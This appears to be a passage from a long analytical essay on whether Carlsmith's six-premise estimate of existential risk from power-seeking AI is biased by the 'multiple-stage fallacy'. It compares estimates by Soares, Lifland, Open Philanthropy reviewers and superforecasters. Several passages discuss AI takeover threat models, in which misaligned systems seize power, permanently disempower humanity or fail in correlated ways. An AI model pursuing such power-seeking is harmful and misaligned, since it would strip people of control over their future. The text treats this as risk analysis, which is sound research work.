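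The drop has two sources. One is the alignment premise, which Soares gave 95 percent in the short version and 90 percent in the long one. The long version adds the assumption that there are strong incentives to build APS systems, but he had put the probability of those incentives at 100 percent, so assuming them should not have changed his estimate. With 95 percent in both versions, the six-premise total would have been 73 percent, halving the drop.

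The other half comes from splitting the final premise. In the short version, Soares gave 95 percent to the claim that deployed, misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe. The long version splits this claim into three stages, to which he gave 95, 95 and 100 percent, for a combined probability of about 90 percent. To keep it at 95, he would have needed roughly 97.5 percent for each of the first two stages, but a scale with steps of five has no value between 95 and 100.

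That is a small example of what Soares was warning about. Near the top of the scale, a difference too small to matter in one estimate adds up when a forecaster repeats it. But rounding can also raise a total. He wrote 100 percent for incentives and for the last premise, and if he meant 98 percent for each, his six-premise total should have been 66 percent. A forecaster who rounds two of six probabilities up to certainty shows little reluctance to give high probabilities.

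Soares's one hurried trial isn't enough to show whether the remaining discrepancy, between 90 and 95 percent for alignment, comes from the habit he describes or just from answering quickly. He had also predicted the drop before choosing his numbers, so he knew which result would support his view. And he used his own idea of dangerous AI instead of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, which makes small differences between his answers harder to interpret.

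Doubling the number of premises lowered Soares's total by a tenth. If Carlsmith's six-premise total were too low in the same proportion, the correct figure would be 5.7 percent instead of 5.1. The error could well be proportionally larger for Carlsmith, since he is less sure of most of the premises. But nothing in Soares's trial suggests an error big enough to make someone who thinks catastrophe is likely estimate its probability at 5 percent.

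In the 2021 thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith had expected people who strongly rejected his total to disagree about the premises, or perhaps to put a lot of weight on scenarios that the premises leave out. He doubted that they would agree with his probabilities for the premises and object only to the practice of assigning them. Soares's table entries show the disagreement about premises that Carlsmith expected. Soares used the same six premises in the same order, multiplied as Carlsmith did, and got 69 percent. Lifland, using the same six, got 30 percent.

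### How many premises the argument requires

Carlsmith also denied that he had artificially lengthened the argument to get a low number. In his replies to Soares's comments, he said that even the intuitive case has at least two separate stages, because AI has to arrive and everyone has to die as a result. He thought a three-stage version was "pretty minimal" too, so the accusation seemed false to him there. In that version, advanced AI has to come by 2070, alignment has to be a real problem, and humanity has to fail to solve it. He argued that reasonable people can doubt each of these stages for largely unrelated reasons, and he thought the same of his six premises.

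Soares partly accepted this. He thought the shorter version did "a bit" to address his concerns, because a style of argument that drives every answer toward 12.5 percent is better than one that drives it toward 1.5 percent. But Carlsmith's three-premise total is well below 12.5 percent. Pulling each premise toward 50 percent would have raised that total, so it can't explain why the total is low.

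The fourth premise in the long version, about a trillion dollars of damage, is the most open to suspicion. As Carlsmith recognises, any AI takeover would almost certainly involve that much harm, so the premise is a stage on the way to losing power and adds no new requirement. A timid forecaster's overall estimate falls with every such stage, but a careful forecaster prevents this by giving the next premise a correspondingly higher probability. Carlsmith included the premise because the world might respond to a disaster on that scale before AI systems took over completely. Soares thought AI would rarely cause damage of that size without going on to kill everyone. If he is right, premise 5 should be close to certain once premise 4 is true, and the intermediate stage should barely lower the overall estimate.

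Carlsmith pointed out that leaving out intermediate stages can also be a problem, because it can hide conditions that the outcome requires. His fifth premise already contains several. In his discussion of how people might correct AI failures, he imagined systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure and manipulating people on a large scale, with humans still able to contain them. Each incident could lead to product recalls, new laws, changed safety standards or international bans. For humanity to lose power permanently, all of those responses have to fail or never happen. Someone who assigns one probability to the whole process may never consider each opportunity to stop it. Carlsmith suggested that expanding his argument into many more premises might be valuable for this reason, though he didn't attempt it.

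One commenter on his draft objected to using six premises for a reason unrelated to whether multiplying them gives a low number. The commenter admired how the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a single simple argument, examines it from every side and often finds a surprising flaw. A chain of six uncertain steps seemed instead to blend parts of many different pictures of the world without testing whether any one of them was coherent. A bad step is also harder to notice in a probabilistic argument, because it changes the number a little rather than breaking the conclusion as it would in a deductive argument. This danger is real, but it gives no reason to expect the final number to be too low rather than too high.

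The same limitation applies to the 1 in 2ⁿ argument. A forecaster who puts every probability near 50 percent will also do so when she skips the stages and estimates the outcome directly (*n* = 1). She would then give even odds to any event, including Carlsmith's example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Kaufman shows how easily people become inconsistent this way. If someone gives 50 percent to going to war, and also 50 percent each to war with Russia and war with China, her numbers are consistent only if she thinks any war would be against both. He concludes that a forecaster has to correct for the pull toward the middle deliberately, and dropping the stages doesn't do that. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe were 5 percent, someone who always answered 50 would come closest with four stages, which give about 6 percent, and would be off by a factor of ten with one.

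## Whether the estimate leaves out other routes to catastrophe

Yudkowsky's remaining complaint is that forecasters ignore other routes to the outcome. According to Arbital, Silver did this in a small way in his forecast. His sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that no fight took place. At 50 percent per stage, dropping the sixth would have raised Silver's answer only from 1.6 to 3.1 percent. In the post that Kaufman quotes, Yudkowsky didn't think this mistake had played a critical role in Silver's forecast, though he had often seen it elsewhere.

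### Catastrophes outside the six premises

Carlsmith set out to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe before 2070 from AI systems that seek power, and he calls his total a lower bound on even that. Somebody might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to deploy. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives described in premise 2. A system that falls short of the definition of an APS system might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for all such cases together, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled".

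Carlsmith left out some other dangers on purpose. AI might give enormous power to the wrong people, or misaligned systems might ruin the future without seeking power. These would be catastrophes from AI, but Carlsmith wasn't estimating their probability, so a critic can't count them as missing from the 5 percent. They may not add much anyway. Lifland, who got 30 percent from the six premises, put the probability of existential catastrophe of any kind from AI at 35 to 40 percent.

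If a share *s* of the risk lies outside the six premises, the total is their product divided by 1 − *s*.

| Share of the risk outside the premises | Total |
|---|---|
| 16 to 28% (Carlsmith's extra point or two) | 6 to 7% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 21% |
| 93% | 77% |

If Carlsmith had overlooked half of the ways AI systems could take over, he should have said 10 percent. Omissions alone would explain the gap between his estimate and Soares's only if he had overlooked more than nine tenths of those ways.

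He doubted that the missing share was anywhere near half. In his replies to Soares's comments, he argued that almost any story of this kind of catastrophe includes a trillion dollars of damage, the loss of human power and a ruined future, so premises 4 to 6 exclude almost nothing. He also thought premise 1 was close to a requirement, because a system without planning and strategic awareness has little reason to seek power. As for premises 2 and 3, he thought the main stories people worry about all involve significant incentives and hard alignment problems. He thought the estimate was most likely to miss cases where incentives are weaker, or where alignment is easy and people "mess up anyway".

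Removing premise 2, probably the easiest to do without, would raise the total only from 5.1 to 6.4 percent if the other five numbers stayed the same. According to a 2025 version of the charge, a takeover doesn't require the strong incentives this premise describes. Carlsmith's three-premise version already omits it, and his total there was no higher.

Carlsmith's other numbers also limit how much risk the missing routes could add. He gives about a 21 percent chance that his first three premises are all true, and about a 25 percent chance of catastrophe if they are. Nearly all the missing risk must therefore lie in the other 79 percent of cases, where APS systems don't become possible, there is little demand for them, or safe ones aren't much harder to build. Carlsmith wrote that he would feel "a *lot* less worried" on learning that one of his premises was false. If he should instead have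 been just as worried, the chance of catastrophe would be 25 percent whether or not the premises held, and so 25 percent overall. A total of 77 percent would require a 91 percent chance of catastrophe in the cases where a premise fails, so AI would have to be several times more dangerous without one of these conditions than with all of them.

Soares doesn't believe anything like that either. When Carlsmith asked which scenarios he had in mind, Soares named mostly accidental deployment, plus other weird and surprising ways to violate some clause of the premises. He gave no number for them, but the probabilities he assigned to his three premises multiply to 77 percent, so even if he were certain of catastrophe, at most 23 percent of the risk could lie outside them.

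Carlsmith's premises, as he explains them, cover some routes to catastrophe that seem to be missing. Soares imagines a team that deploys a clearly unsafe system because a state is already running a copy of the code recklessly and the team thinks its own deployment is the smaller danger. Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 3 is supposed to cover Soares's case, since his explanation of the premise includes people who knowingly deploy a dangerous system under competitive pressure. A reader who takes "superficially attractive to deploy" to mean "apparently safe" would leave this case out and give the premise too low a number.

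### Making survival the outcome with many conditions

Soares's other complaint could account for a much larger error. He fears that Carlsmith's final number comes from his choice of "which side gets the conjunctions". Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs several things to happen, so humanity survives if any one of them doesn't, whereas Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs several things to happen.

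Carlsmith's appendix does contain two versions of the argument about survival. In the shorter one, humanity avoids catastrophe if APS systems don't become possible and affordable by 2070 (35 percent). If they do, it avoids catastrophe if safe ones aren't much harder to build than dangerous ones that look good enough to deploy (65 percent). If they are, it can still hope that the deployed systems don't disempower people on a catastrophic scale (80 percent). The chance that at least one of these holds is:

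0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.95

Each of the three numbers, like the total, is 100 percent minus its counterpart in the negative version. Humanity still survives if any one premise turns out favorably.

Soares objects that this comparison can't reveal the fault he is worried about. Someone who knows nothing about AI could answer 50 percent to everything. She would get a 12.5 percent chance of catastrophe from the three negative premises and an 87.5 percent chance of survival from the three positive ones, so her two answers would agree exactly.

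Carlsmith replied that he had mainly meant the positive versions to catch a different bias, that of people who think it more virtuous to be sceptical and so give a low probability to whatever claim they are considering. The positive wording works well for this. A forecaster who gives every claim 30 percent gets a chance of catastrophe below 3 percent from the negative version and of 34 percent from the positive one, and the discrepancy should alert her to the bias. Hedging toward 50 percent produces no discrepancy, so Soares is right that the appendix does not answer his objection.

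He offers an example of the kind of argument he would like to see next to Carlsmith's. For humanity to reach 2070 alive, it needs all three of these:

1. at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent)
2. an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy (75 percent)
3. a research culture that is competently alert to the problem (60 percent)

Multiplying them gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival, and so a 77.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Soares says these aren't his numbers. He chose them as what someone trying to be virtuously uncertain might write, and none of them looks extreme. The person who always answers 50 percent would now put the chance of catastrophe at 87.5 percent, seven times what she got from Carlsmith's three premises.

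Soares wants forecasters to reconcile a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival. This is much harder than the exercise in the appendix, because they can't get the second set of numbers by subtracting the first from 100. Carlsmith said he found the idea helpful and wanted to work out a version of the survival argument he could endorse.

He also thought that the example depends almost entirely on whether survival requires all three conditions, and he was sure that the probability that it does is below 100 percent. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. Soares's multiplication sets the chance of survival in all such cases to zero. The table shows the result if humanity has some chance of surviving when at least one condition is missing, and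 is certain to survive when all three are met.

| Chance of survival if a condition is missing | Overall chance of survival | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| 20% | 38% | 62% |
| 50% | 61% | 39% |
| 94% | 95% | 5% |

The 38 percent in the second row is 22.5 percent plus a fifth of the remaining 77.5 percent, so even that modest allowance raises the chance of survival by more than two thirds. Anyone who accepts Soares's three illustrative numbers but still puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent must give humanity a 94 percent chance of survival when it is short of time, faces a hard problem, or has careless researchers. Carlsmith might well defend a high figure here, since he expects warning shots and years of useful experience with weaker systems. But working through his six premises never requires him to state that figure, which a critic could usefully challenge.

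The example also has the third fault, though it omits a route to survival rather than to catastrophe. Soares gives APS systems a 15 percent chance of not becoming possible by 2070, and he says most of his hope comes from having more time than he expects. If the technology doesn't arrive, humanity survives to 2070 however hard alignment is and however careless the researchers are. If 15 of the 50 percentage points in the first condition are cases of this kind, the chance of survival rises from 22.5 to about 31 percent.

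Carlsmith's remaining worry was what it means to give a probability to "you need all three". He already gives some probability to survival without them, so the claim seems to be about what that probability ought to be, and he dislikes putting probabilities on his own probabilities. He suggested asking instead how likely he would be to become confident of the claim after a certain amount of further thought. The question in the second row of the table avoids this difficulty because it is about the chance of survival when a condition is missing, which is an ordinary conditional probability.

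### Lifland's winning positions

Lifland's objection to the framing resembles Soares's, but Lifland explains his with board games. A good player looks for positions from which she would be confident of winning, such as a set of cards that will keep earning points, and plans how to reach one, rather than only trying to avoid losing. He thinks people should reason about AI in the same way, and that asking only how a catastrophe might happen leads them to underestimate the risk.

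In the final position he has in mind, aligned APS systems are filling the universe with things of value, and there is essentially no chance that anyone will create a misaligned system that could ruin it. He also describes a position that humanity might reach earlier, in which the main developers agree to slow down, use safe systems short of the APS definition to watch for dangerous ones, and do a great deal of alignment research in the time gained, perhaps with the help of computer emulations of human brains. He grants that asking about catastrophe should be fine in principle, but he objects to how the question affects people's intuitions and wants them at least to make both estimates and reconcile them.

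Carlsmith thought this was too broad. The probability of a nearly ideal future also depends on whether people misuse aligned AI, whether some other disaster comes first, and whether the world ends up merely mediocre, all of which were outside the scope of his report. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody will deploy a system that could disempower humanity, and that he could have emphasized this more. Lifland accepted that disasters unrelated to AI were irrelevant. But he answered that a state can be stable enough to prevent catastrophe without being close to ideal, and that a forecaster needs to know which states those are.

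Lifland is right about that, but getting to 2070 doesn't require a stable state. Suppose APS systems exist from 2050 onward with a 1 percent chance of taking over each year, and nobody ever finds a lasting solution. Humanity then has an 82 percent chance of reaching 2070 and only a 13 percent chance of lasting until 2250. A forecaster who imagines winning positions will tend to think about the second figure, while Carlsmith was estimating something like the first. He says that his numbers are for 2070 and that later dates would raise them. Some of the apparent bias in the framing may therefore come from a change of deadline.

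### The same fault in arguments for doom

In July 2022 Soares published a full list of conditions for survival in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. People kept telling him that he seemed to think ruin required an unlikely series of events, and they couldn't see why he was so confident it would happen. He replied that most of the ways things could go end in ruin, and only a narrow range lead to survival. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI "in our lifetimes" at more than 90 percent, not counting misuse.

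His conditions fall into three groups. First, the world must be in a state where somebody could use AI to end the danger, which requires a workable plan, a leading organisation that accepts it and has time to carry it out, and governments that don't get in the way. Second, researchers must solve the technical problem and see every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. Third, the organisation that builds the AI first must be well run, with managers who can tell real solutions from fake ones under severe pressure and staff who notice warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

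A reader who gave each item a moderate probability and multiplied would get almost no chance of survival. Suppose there are ten conditions, each with a 75 percent chance. If they are independent, humanity has a 6 percent chance of meeting all ten. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the people in charge are competent. Each condition has a 98 percent chance if they are and a 52 percent chance if they aren't, and the conditions are otherwise independent. Each still has a 75 percent chance overall, but the chance of meeting all ten is 41 percent. A forecaster who multiplied the 75 percent figures anyway would be too pessimistic, through the same failure to update on earlier stages that Soares found in Silver.

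Soares anticipates this objection, imagining a reader who accuses him of "the dual fallacy". He admits that his conditions are correlated, mainly because one general level of competence affects all of them. Some can also make up for others, since a good enough technical solution might work even in a badly run organisation. He accepts that no number of further conditions could push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, but he thinks that chance is small. His evidence is the American government's response to COVID-19, which included a ban on private testing, and the tiny amount of serious work on alignment.

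This is a fair defence against the charge, but it makes the list much less important to the argument. His 90 percent comes mostly from a direct judgement that humanity is unlikely to become much more competent about AI than it has been about other things, not from multiplying the conditions. Someone who put the chance of that improvement at 50 percent could accept every item on the list and still expect survival to be about as likely as not.

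A commenter called titotal complained that Soares's list also treats it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without stating this as a premise. The assumption is close to premise 5 in Carlsmith's argument, to which he gave 40 percent. Rob Bensinger replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. He gave the example of Go, where only about a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best program. That is a reason to give the premise a high probability but not to leave it out, since a reader who sees only the list of survival conditions may never think to question it.

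Alex Lintz based a simpler model on a conversation with Soares. In *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* (2022), he argues that humanity needs a sufficient combination of technical alignment research, careful decisions about deployment and coordination between the groups that might deploy such systems. Strength in one area can therefore make up for weakness in another. If governments were competent enough to agree on a ban on dangerous AI and enforce it, for example, the technical problem could wait. If two safeguards each have an independent 50 percent chance of working, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 25 percent if humanity needs both and 75 percent if either is enough. A forecaster who lists the safeguards as separate requirements assumes that humanity needs both.

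A pessimist who never multiplies conditions for survival can still overestimate the risk when adding up routes to catastrophe. Ten independent routes with a 10 percent chance each give a 65 percent chance that at least one leads to disaster. At 2 percent each, the chance is 18 percent. Few people can tell from reading about a scenario whether it deserves 10 percent or 2, and a forecaster who avoids extreme numbers will tend to choose the higher figure. Pessimists seldom show this calculation. More often they say only that the case for doom is disjunctive, so nobody can check what each route contributes.

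A fictional dialogue on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the pessimists write, applies the charge more directly to the pessimists themselves. It concerns generalisation, meaning whether good behaviour that an AI system learned in training will carry over to new situations. The pessimist in the dialogue argues that at some point AI systems become too powerful for people to correct. If two dozen things change at that point, the pessimist says, developers may foresee three quarters of them, but some of their solutions will fail on the first real attempt, and nobody will have prepared for the remaining changes.

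The optimist asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If developers had a 95 percent chance of handling each of 24 changes, and the outcomes were independent, they would have only a 29 percent chance of handling them all. For a 90 percent chance overall, they would need 99.6 percent on each, which sounds absurdly confident. But the same argument could have been used to claim that nobody would ever build a program that makes pleasing pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right. Such programs exist, and the separate problems turned out not to be independent. The pessimist calls the question stupid and doesn't answer it.

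A reader supplied a better reply than his. Early image generators were terrible, and developers improved them gradually because a bad picture does little harm. The comparison shows that problems that look separate can have a common solution, but it doesn't show that anyone would find that solution without being allowed to fail first. Another reader suggested checking whether developers had prevented earlier problems or only fixed them after noticing them. A record of prevention would be a reason to expect them to prevent the next problem, and a record of late fixes would be a reason to expect them to miss it. So even if the 24 changes are strongly correlated, humanity's chances may still be poor.

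In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes using two kinds of argument to set lower and upper bounds on the probability. An argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, because the forecaster may have missed some routes to catastrophe. The upper bound comes from the "survival stories" of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who list four ways humanity could survive. AI progress might stop for technical reasons, people might decide to stop it, the systems might be aligned, or humans might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, gives a probability of catastrophe that is an upper bound, because the forecaster may have missed some routes to survival. Dung gives an example that is easy to miss, a world with many powerful misaligned systems where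 none can take over because the others would stop it.

He doesn't think a forecaster can fix this by adding a story called "anything else", since she can't judge the probability of scenarios she hasn't thought of. He would rather make both estimates and check them against each other. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of them must be wrong.

Dung's bounds protect only against missing scenarios, though, and still depend on how the forecaster judges the scenarios she has listed. Someone who gives each of the four survival stories an even chance of failing gets an upper bound of about 6 percent, so the timid forecaster Soares worries about would again end up close to Carlsmith's number.

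## What other forecasters got from the same six premises

Seven of the people who have put numbers on Carlsmith's six premises got totals ranging from 0.00002 percent to 65 percent. If multiplying the premises pushes cautious people toward a particular answer, the totals should cluster. For example, anyone who hedges at 50 percent on every premise gets 1.6 percent, whatever they believe about AI.

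Open Philanthropy asked for these numbers in a questionnaire, which it sent with the draft of Carlsmith's report to philosophers, AI researchers and others. The instructions appear in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a copy filled in by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel. Open Philanthropy told reviewers to read the report first, then comment on each part of the argument and give rough probabilities, which it preferred to words like "plausible" or "unlikely". Carlsmith was available for questions while they read and later wrote replies into the reviews.

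Carlsmith published twelve reviews, two of them anonymous, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table below shows seven reviewers' estimates beside his own. Each is a percentage, conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| | 1. APS systems possible | 2. Strong incentives | 3. Alignment much harder | 4. Very large harm | 5. Humanity loses power | 6. Existential catastrophe | Stated total |
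|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
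| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44 percent, but he deliberately gave a higher total. Everyone else's total is the product of their six numbers, or very close to it. Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's, so forecasters can use the same six premises and reach very different answers. The seven reviewers also didn't hedge at 50 percent, since only seven of their 42 numbers lie between 40 and 60 percent.

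The middle of the range seems to support the charge better. The median total of all twelve reviewers is just under 3 percent, not far from 1.6 percent. But Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so they aren't a random sample, and some already knew the argument well. Garfinkel, for instance, had met many of its points in earlier drafts and in conversation with Carlsmith.

The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own, which may have pulled their estimates toward his. Four reviewers gave the premise about strong incentives the same 80 percent he did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose total was 0.5 percent, matched him on three of the six premises. These reviewers may have agreed with him, or they may have seen no reason to change his numbers. If they just saw no reason to change them, reviewers who had never seen his numbers would probably have disagreed even more widely.

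### Signs of conditioning in the reviews

Some reviewers clearly did take the earlier premises into account. One anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, gave only a 10 percent chance that power-seeking AI would do a trillion dollars of damage, but a 90 percent chance that humanity would permanently lose power if it did. David Wallace gave APS systems a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2070, but gave 95 percent to very large harm and 75 percent to permanent disempowerment, each assuming the premises before it held. Soares says probabilities should rise like this after an early surprise. The two reviewers still ended up at about 2 percent, because each found one of the premises very unlikely.

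Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagree about how correlated failures across AI systems would be, and Carlsmith takes the pessimists' side. In his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argues that competition would keep misaligned AI systems in check, as it does with aggressive states and powerful companies. He thinks humanity would lose power only if many different systems failed in a very correlated way and deceived people together. He finds it implausible that American and Chinese military AI systems, built to fight each other, would do that.

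Carlsmith replied that the failures have an obvious common cause. If nobody has worked out how to build aligned APS systems, everybody who builds APS systems will build misaligned ones. The systems wouldn't need to cooperate either, since people compete with one another and chimpanzees still have no power over their own future.

This is the complaint about unconditioned stages, applied within a single premise. Aschenbrenner gave permanent disempowerment 20 percent, half of Carlsmith's figure, partly because he pictured many separate failures where Carlsmith saw one. So a forecaster can make this mistake, if it is one, without multiplying any probabilities. Aschenbrenner's answer is that rival misaligned systems would still obstruct each other and give people time to respond. Carlsmith thought this would allow a temporary fix at best.

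### Two reviewers who distrusted their own products

Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wrote in the comments on the published reviews that his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than his six numbers implied, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. He raised his overall estimate from 44 percent, the product of the six, to 65 percent. He made this correction even though he had shown little reluctance to assign high probabilities, having given four of the premises 90 percent or more.

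The table published with the reviews also lists an argument from minimal deference to pessimists among Kokotajlo's objections. The general idea is that someone who disagrees with the pessimists should still allow some chance that they are right, and even a small chance can add several percentage points to her total, as it did with Soares's 77 percent.

A forecaster who defers to others should defer to the optimists too, but they have much less influence in a weighted average. If Carlsmith averaged his 5 percent equally with Kokotajlo's number, he would get 35 percent, while averaging it equally with Thorstad's would lower it only to 2.5 percent. The geometric mean treats a tenfold difference the same way in either direction. It would give about 18 percent and about 0.01 percent, so Thorstad would have far more influence than Kokotajlo. The argument for deference therefore depends on how a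 forecaster should combine opinions, as well as on whose opinions deserve weight. It doesn't depend on how many stages she used, so any increase it justifies isn't a correction for the multiple-stage fallacy.

Garfinkel's case is better evidence for the charge because he is not a pessimist. He commented that his 0.4 percent estimate had surprised him, since he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He was sympathetic to the possibility that the conjunctive format had biased the result downward, even if the argument really is highly conjunctive. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to that possibility too and was thinking about how to deal with it.

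If Garfinkel's direct guess was 2 percent, multiplying lowered his estimate by a factor of five, to 0.4 percent. That is a much bigger effect than Soares found in his own numbers, and it would explain more than half of the gap between Garfinkel and Carlsmith, measured as a ratio. The same factor can't apply to everyone, since five times Lifland's total would be 150 percent. It also isn't clear that Garfinkel's direct guess was the better estimate, because people who dislike extreme probabilities may avoid saying 0.4 percent and settle on 2.

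In his review, he also said he found it hard to give the central claim a probability because he couldn't picture the world after humanity had lost power, or how the AI systems would exercise theirs. He asked whether Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by emulated human minds, would count as permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith thought that depended on whether the emulations counted as human and on how far people had intended the change. Two reviewers with the same expectations about AI could give different numbers for premise 5 because they answer such questions differently.

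### How much of each gap lies in the premises

Ratios are the natural way to divide up these gaps, because the premises combine by multiplication. Kokotajlo's 65 percent is about 12.7 times Carlsmith's 5.1. His premise numbers account for a factor of 8.5, and what he added afterwards for a factor of 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that each part has a definite share:

ln 12.7 ≈ ln 8.5 + ln 1.5, or 2.54 ≈ 2.14 + 0.40

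About five sixths of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Carlsmith's estimates therefore comes from the probabilities they gave the six premises, and one sixth from what Kokotajlo added beyond the premises. Neither of them made this calculation, and the shares depend on the scale. In percentage points, the premises account for 38 of the 60 points, or a little under two thirds.

Permanent disempowerment, to which Kokotajlo gave 95 percent and Carlsmith 40, accounts for about a third of the logarithmic distance between their overall estimates, more than any other premise. The difficulty of alignment accounts for a quarter, and the remaining four premises together for a quarter.

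The same method works for the three-premise numbers that Soares gave in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio | Share of the logarithmic distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 | 9% |
| Alignment is much harder | 35% | 95% | 2.7 | 35% |
| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.75 | 55% |

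Only about a tenth of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates comes from disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive. More than half comes from disagreement about what happens after people deploy misaligned systems, even though both assume by that point that the technology exists and that alignment is hard. Soares thought his own numbers were a bit too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy, so he would put his true position somewhat further from Carlsmith's than the table shows.

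Among the optimists, almost half of the gap between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's comes from the difficulty of alignment, and over a third comes from permanent disempowerment. Aschenbrenner names correction (whether people could stop a misaligned system) and catastrophe as his two main disagreements with Carlsmith, but his 25 percent estimate for APS systems by 2070 lowers his total more than either.

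None of this shows that the method is sound. The calculation takes the reviewers' numbers as given, and the charge is that the format makes people write down numbers that are too low. Since all the reviewers used the same six premises, a bias that affected them all equally would make every total too low but leave their disagreements intact.

Nanda and Levinstein are the reviewers most likely to have committed the multiple-stage fallacy. Both gave every premise at least an even chance, and both ended up with an overall estimate of around 10 percent. Among the seven reviewers, only Kokotajlo and Lifland went as high as 90 percent on any of the first five premises. The other five either had real doubts or felt that numbers that high would look overconfident.

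A commenter on the reviews argued that high probabilities in a long list of premises deserve less suspicion than they get. Giving a premise 100 percent is no bolder than leaving it out, and nobody thinks a forecaster is rash for not listing every condition she takes for granted. She could, for example, add the premise that vacuum collapse won't have destroyed the universe in the meantime. Ten such premises, each given 99 percent, would cut the overall probability by almost a tenth for no good reason.

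The earlier correction for timidity in Carlsmith's numbers squared the odds on each premise. Doing the same with the other forecasters' numbers shows how much a strong pull toward 50% could have changed their estimates.

| | Product of the six numbers | Product with the odds squared |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 80% |
| Lifland | 30% | 64% |
| Levinstein | 11% | 25% |
| Nanda | 9% | 18% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 5.3% |
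| Tarsney | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.03% |

The correction at least doubles the totals of Lifland, Levinstein and Nanda, so reluctance to give extreme numbers could matter a good deal for people who find most of the premises likely. It hardly raises the totals of Carlsmith or Tarsney, and it makes Garfinkel's even more optimistic. If that reluctance did affect these reviews, the reviewers disagree about AI even more than their published totals suggest.

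### The superforecasters

The reviewers were mostly people already interested in the subject. For an outside check, Open Philanthropy gave a $231,000 contract to Good Judgment, a company that supplies forecasts by superforecasters, to review Carlsmith's report. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over when FTX collapsed.

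According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, completed almost the same questionnaire as the earlier reviewers, with the added question about the multiple-stage fallacy. They worked alone at first, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and where other superforecasters joined in. Everyone had a last chance to update their forecasts in May 2023.

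| Premise | Carlsmith | Median, working alone | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Very large harm | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the numbers above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
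| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023, the product of the superforecasters' medians was twice Carlsmith's for the first three premises but about a fiftieth of his for the last three. A general reluctance to give high numbers wouldn't produce that pattern. They gave some premises probabilities of 80 and 90 percent, but put the chance of humanity permanently losing power at only 5 percent, even given a trillion dollars of damage.

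The final total of 1 percent is five times the product of the medians. That gap would fit the charge, but it can also arise when every forecaster multiplies correctly, because a median total needn't equal the product of the median premises. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 100 and 10 percent, another gives them 10 and 100, and a third gives both 10. The median for each premise is 10 percent, so the product of the medians is 1 percent. The forecasters' own totals are 10, 10 and 1 percent, so the median total is 10 percent. In the earlier round, the product of the medians was instead three times the median total.

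The individual answers from that round are more useful. Thirteen of the 21 forecasters gave a total that matched the product of their own six numbers, allowing for rounding. Three gave totals clearly higher than their products (15 percent versus 0.4 percent, 5 percent versus 0.007 percent, and 5 percent versus 2.8 percent), and one gave a lower total (12 percent versus 16 percent). The other four gave ranges, left gaps or answered under two definitions, so their totals can't be cleanly compared with their products.

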